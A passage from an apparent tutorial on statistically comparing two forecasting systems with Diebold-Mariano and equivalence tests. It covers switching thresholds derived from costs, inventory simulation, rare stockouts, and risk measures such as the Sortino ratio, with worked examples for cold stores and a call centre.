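Suppose switching is worthwhile only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than 3. The statistic is then (1 − 3)/0.239, or −8.4. The analyst can also run the test in the other direction, with a null hypothesis that the advantage is at least 3, and reject it when the statistic is below −1.645. Here the statistic is far below that cutoff, so the advantage is real but too small to justify switching.

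Showing that a difference is too small can take much less data than showing that it exists. If the true reduction is 1, a planner needs 19,600 hours, more than two years, for an 80 percent chance of a significant result against zero. For an 80 percent chance of showing that the reduction is below 3, the planner needs

T = (2.49 × 50/2)² ≈ 3,900 hours,

where 2.49 is 1.645 + 0.84 and the 2 is the distance between the true reduction and the threshold. That is a little over five months, provided those months are typical of the year.

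As with the ordinary test, a planner who has no prior opinion and worries equally about both kinds of mistake should switch whenever the estimated advantage exceeds θ, even if the excess is not statistically significant.

### Showing that two forecasts are close enough

To show that a difference is too small to matter, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is large. The usual version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* sets out for a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of −θ and θ, the analyst concludes that two forecasts are equivalent if

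(d̄ + θ)/SE > 1.645 and (d̄ − θ)/SE < −1.645.

This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. The level is 90 percent because each test uses 5 percent in one tail. For the hourly forecasts with θ = 3, the statistics are 16.7 and −8.4, so the two forecasts are equivalent for this purpose even though they differ significantly. With bounds of 1 tonne, the statistics for the twelve-month trial are 3.4 and 0.3. The second test does not reject, so the trial establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

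A company that runs two systems and wants to retire one needs both bounds. When a free method might replace an expensive one, only the lower bound matters. The company can accept slightly worse forecasts, but it needs evidence that the lost accuracy costs no more than the licence fee.

### Deriving the threshold

In medicine, the smallest difference that matters is often based on what patients report. For lower back pain on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* puts it at 9 millimetres, where patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. Fitzgerald, in lecture slides on equivalence testing in economics, calls the choice of bounds a subjective judgment. *baymedr*, a paper on statistical software, leaves the choice to experts in the field.

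A planner can often calculate the threshold instead. Under the stock formula, cost is proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast error, σ. If one unit of standard deviation costs k euros a year for each item, and a company has N items, lowering it from σ₁ to σ₂ saves N × k × (σ₁ − σ₂) a year. A small reduction in mean squared error lowers the standard deviation by roughly that reduction divided by 2σ. Setting the saving equal to the yearly cost of switching, K, gives

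θ = 2σK/(N × k).

Suppose the hourly forecasts are for the electricity use of 50 cold stores, and the company buys power for each store an hour ahead. Each unused kilowatt-hour costs €0.10, and each kilowatt-hour it is short costs €0.30. The cheapest policy covers demand in 75 percent of hours, and k is (0.10 + 0.30) × 0.318 × 8,760, or about €1,110 a year. The new system costs €5,400 a year to license and €9,000 to install. The company spreads the installation cost over three years, so K is €8,400 a year. With σ = 10, the threshold is about 3.

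Every number in this calculation is available before the trial, since σ comes from the current system's record. Fixing θ then matters because an analyst who has seen the results can find a reason for a threshold just above or just below the estimate.

The number of items can change the decision without changing the forecasts. The table holds the switching cost, the mean squared errors and their standard error constant as the company grows.

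| Cold stores | Smallest reduction that matters | DM statistic against it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | −8.4 | Real but too small |
| 150 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Saving about equals cost |
| 500 | 0.3 | 2.9 | Worth switching |

The DM statistic against a difference of zero is 4.2 in every row. In the middle row, more data might show whether the saving exceeds the cost, but the planner would lose little by choosing wrongly because the two are probably close.

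The cost of a shortage is usually the least certain input to the calculation. If this cost were €0.10 instead of €0.30, the threshold for 50 stores would be 4.8, and at €0.90 it would be 2.2. Both are well above the interval's upper end of 1.47, so the company can reject the new system without knowing the exact cost. Where large packs or manual overrides limit the benefit of better forecasts, the true threshold is higher.

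Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera (2016), in *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals*, approached the threshold differently, by estimating the most that a user would pay for a better forecast. They studied daily calls to an Italian energy company's call centre and converted each forecast into the number of agents needed to answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. They then imagined a manager who earns €43 a day, plus €10 if staffing is within 5 percent of the ideal number. Outside that range the manager loses between €1.25 and €10, and moderate under-staffing carries a larger penalty than moderate over-staffing.

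The manager could use a free forecast, the number of calls on the same day of the previous week. Over 351 days, the best alternatives would have earned the manager up to €1,687 more than the free forecast, and a simple model for count data €912 more. If an alternative cost €2,000, the manager should keep the free forecast, however small the p-value. Because the pay scheme is invented, these figures show a hypothetical manager's earnings, not the call centre's savings.

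### Using cost as the loss

Economists have long argued for evaluating forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. Their later paper, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), observes that meteorologists have kept up this approach while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention it. It illustrates the issues using a decision problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

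Suppose a stock planner must decide whether to pay €200 for a rush delivery that would prevent a possible €1,000 stockout. The delivery is worth buying if the chance of a stockout is above 20 percent. If one system forecasts a 5 percent chance and another 15 percent, the planner doesn't order the delivery in either case, so the two forecasts have the same value, whichever is more accurate. Forecasts of 15 and 25 percent lead to different actions and usually to different costs. Granger and Pesaran's application to the stock market also involves a threshold, because an investor can profit from predictable returns only if the gains exceed the cost of trading.

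In *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, Granger and Machina derive the loss function from the user's decision problem. The DM test can use this function because Diebold and Mariano do not require the loss to be quadratic or symmetric. For stock, the cost in a given week depends on earlier errors as well as the latest one, because a high forecast last month may have left enough stock to cover a low one today. The test can still be applied in principle, because it uses only the series of differences in cost between the two forecasts.

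The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the ordering policy the company actually uses, including its review period, delivery time, pack sizes and treatment of unfilled orders.
2. Run each forecast through that policy over the same past demand, starting from the same stock. Set each system's safety stock from its own earlier errors, using only what the planner would have known at the time.
3. Record the cost of holding, shortages and ordering in every period, and drop the first periods, before the new orders arrive.
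4. Subtract the new system's cost from the current system's cost in each period.
5. Test the average difference against the cost of switching per period.

When the test compares costs in euros instead of squared errors, the switching cost can be used directly as the threshold. Suppose a two-year simulation shows an average saving of €300 a week with a standard error of €90, and switching costs €160 a week. The DM statistic is 3.3 against zero and 1.6 against the switching cost. The new system almost certainly lowers operating costs. It probably also pays for itself, but the evidence for that falls just short of significance.

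Companies often have only sales figures as a record of past demand, and these understate demand in weeks when the shelves were empty. A system that correctly forecast the higher demand would then appear to have ordered too much. The analyst should put a value on the stock left at the end of the test, or a system that happened to run its stock down in the last few weeks will look cheaper than it is.

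### What becomes harder

Stock carries over, so one decision can affect costs in many periods. Suppose a shop has 11 units, sells 2 a week and buys in packs of 12 that arrive at once. One system sets a target of 12 units and orders today. The other sets a target of 6 and orders three weeks later. If a unit costs €1 a week to hold, the first system costs €12 more in each of those three weeks, and the difference is zero once both have the same stock. Treating the three weekly differences as independent observations counts one decision three times.

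The h − 1 rule does not account for this overlap, which comes from the stock and not from the forecast horizon. The analyst should include enough lags to cover the time an order affects stock, and use fixed-smoothing critical values. Adding up costs over longer blocks, such as quarters, also removes much of the autocorrelation but leaves fewer observations. If the differences remain strongly autocorrelated, no choice of lags will make the test reliable, as the simulations in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* showed for forecast errors.

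Rare stockouts cause a worse problem. Suppose a new system costs €30 more a week in stock holding but prevents a €5,000 stockout that would otherwise happen in 1 percent of weeks, for an average saving of €20 a week. In two years of data, there is a 35 percent chance that no such stockout would have occurred. The new system would then cost €30 more every week and appear certain to be worse. If exactly one had occurred, the average saving would be €18 a week and the DM statistic only 0.4. The test would need about 93 years of weekly data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving.

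Besides pooling products with unrelated stockouts, the analyst can replace the realised shortage in each period with the expected shortage, calculated from the stock and an estimated distribution of demand. This reduces the random variation caused by the timing of stockouts, but the test result then depends on how well the analyst has estimated the top few percent of demand.

Many of the differences will be exactly zero because both forecasts led to the same order, as they did in most of Robette's cases. The test remains valid with these zeros, but they add little information. If only a fifth of the periods have a non-zero difference, and the average difference in those periods is small compared with its variation, the test needs about five times as many periods as it would if every period had differences like those. Dropping the zeros is a mistake because the company pays the switching cost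 in every period, even when the new forecast changes nothing. If every difference is zero, the statistic cannot be computed, but the planner has learned that the choice of forecast did not affect costs under this policy over this record.

A result based on costs also holds only for the policy and prices in the simulation. Kourentzes and colleagues point out that forecasts tuned on simulated stock results will change if the target service level changes or if customers wait for missing units instead of buying elsewhere. A company that moves from weekly to daily orders should therefore run its comparison again. A test on squared errors would give the same result as before, but this is of limited value if squared error was the wrong loss under both policies.

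### Simulation and uncertain costs

Kolassa offers a simulation framework that organisations can use to examine how accuracy relates to business value in their own operations. An account on the website Demand Planning of Robette's study also encourages readers to repeat the analysis in their own setting.

Some simulations generate artificial demand instead of replaying past demand. The analyst can then run 10,000 artificial years, which solves the shortage of stockouts. But this also makes the p-value meaningless, because the analyst can shrink it by running more years. The artificial demand may still not resemble real demand, and the analyst can examine that only by changing the assumptions and comparing the savings.

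A planner may know only that a shortage costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a surplus, and which forecast is better can depend on the exact ratio. Testing at a few ratios and reporting only the most favourable result produces too many false rejections. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, developed a test for the whole range. The analyst computes a DM statistic at every ratio, takes the largest, and finds its critical value with a block bootstrap. A rejection means that the new forecast is better at some ratio in the range. If the analyst uses the smallest statistic instead, a rejection means that the new forecast is better at every ratio, which is more useful to a planner who doesn't know the exact one.

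In Barendse and Patton's simulations, this method controlled the rate of false rejections. A standard joint test at several values, run at the 5 percent level, falsely rejected up to 50 percent of the time, and the Bonferroni correction had low power.

### Average gains and bad periods

Two systems with the same average saving can expose a company to very different risks. Philippe Goulet Coulombe proposes in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* that forecasters apply investors' risk measures to the loss differential. The Sharpe ratio is the standardised difference computed without autocovariances. The Sortino ratio counts only the periods in which the new forecast did worse:

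Sortino = d̄ / √[(1/T) Σ min(dₜ, 0)²].

The Omega ratio divides total gains by total losses. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the cumulative gain from an earlier peak.

Suppose system A saves €140 in each of eight weeks out of ten and costs €60 more in each of two separate weeks, while system B saves €200 in each of nine weeks and costs €800 more in the other.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
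| Average saving per week | €100 | €100 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| Sortino ratio | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Omega ratio | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Maximum drawdown | €60 | €800 |

In Goulet Coulombe's comparison of US unemployment forecasts four quarters ahead, from 2007 to 2019, a random forest's mean squared error was 20 percent lower than a simple benchmark's, and a neural network's was 18 percent lower. The random forest had a Sortino ratio of 4.8 and the neural network only 0.5, because the neural network's bad quarters were much worse. In forecasts of US output growth one quarter ahead, neural networks had a larger average gain than the Survey of Professional Forecasters but a lower Sortino ratio (1.09 versus 1.80).

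These ratios suit squared errors better than costs. A cost already reflects how damaging each shortage was, so a large company that can absorb a bad month should normally choose between forecasts on average cost alone. A small company that has little cash, or would lose a contract after a single failure, has good reason to care about the worst weeks. The ratios also have no units, so the planner cannot compare them with the cost of switching. Bastianin and colleagues measured risk in euros instead, by calculating the guaranteed payment that a cautious manager would value as highly as the uncertain earnings from each forecast. Either way, bad periods are few by definition, and Goulet Coulombe treats his ratios for periods of 13 to 17 quarters as only suggestive.

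### What to report

A reader who wants to act on a comparison needs seven pieces of information. The right-hand column gives them for the 50 cold stores.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss function | Squared error in kilowatt-hours, averaged over stores within each hour |
| Number of periods (T) | 43,800 hours |
| Horizon (h) | One hour |
| Variance estimator and critical value | Bartlett weights with M = 209, fixed-smoothing critical value of 1.97 |
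| Average difference in operating units | Mean squared error lower by 1, worth about €2,800 a year |
| 95 percent interval | 0.53 to 1.47, or about €1,500 to €4,100 a year |
| Smallest difference that matters, set before the trial | 3, or €8,400 a year |
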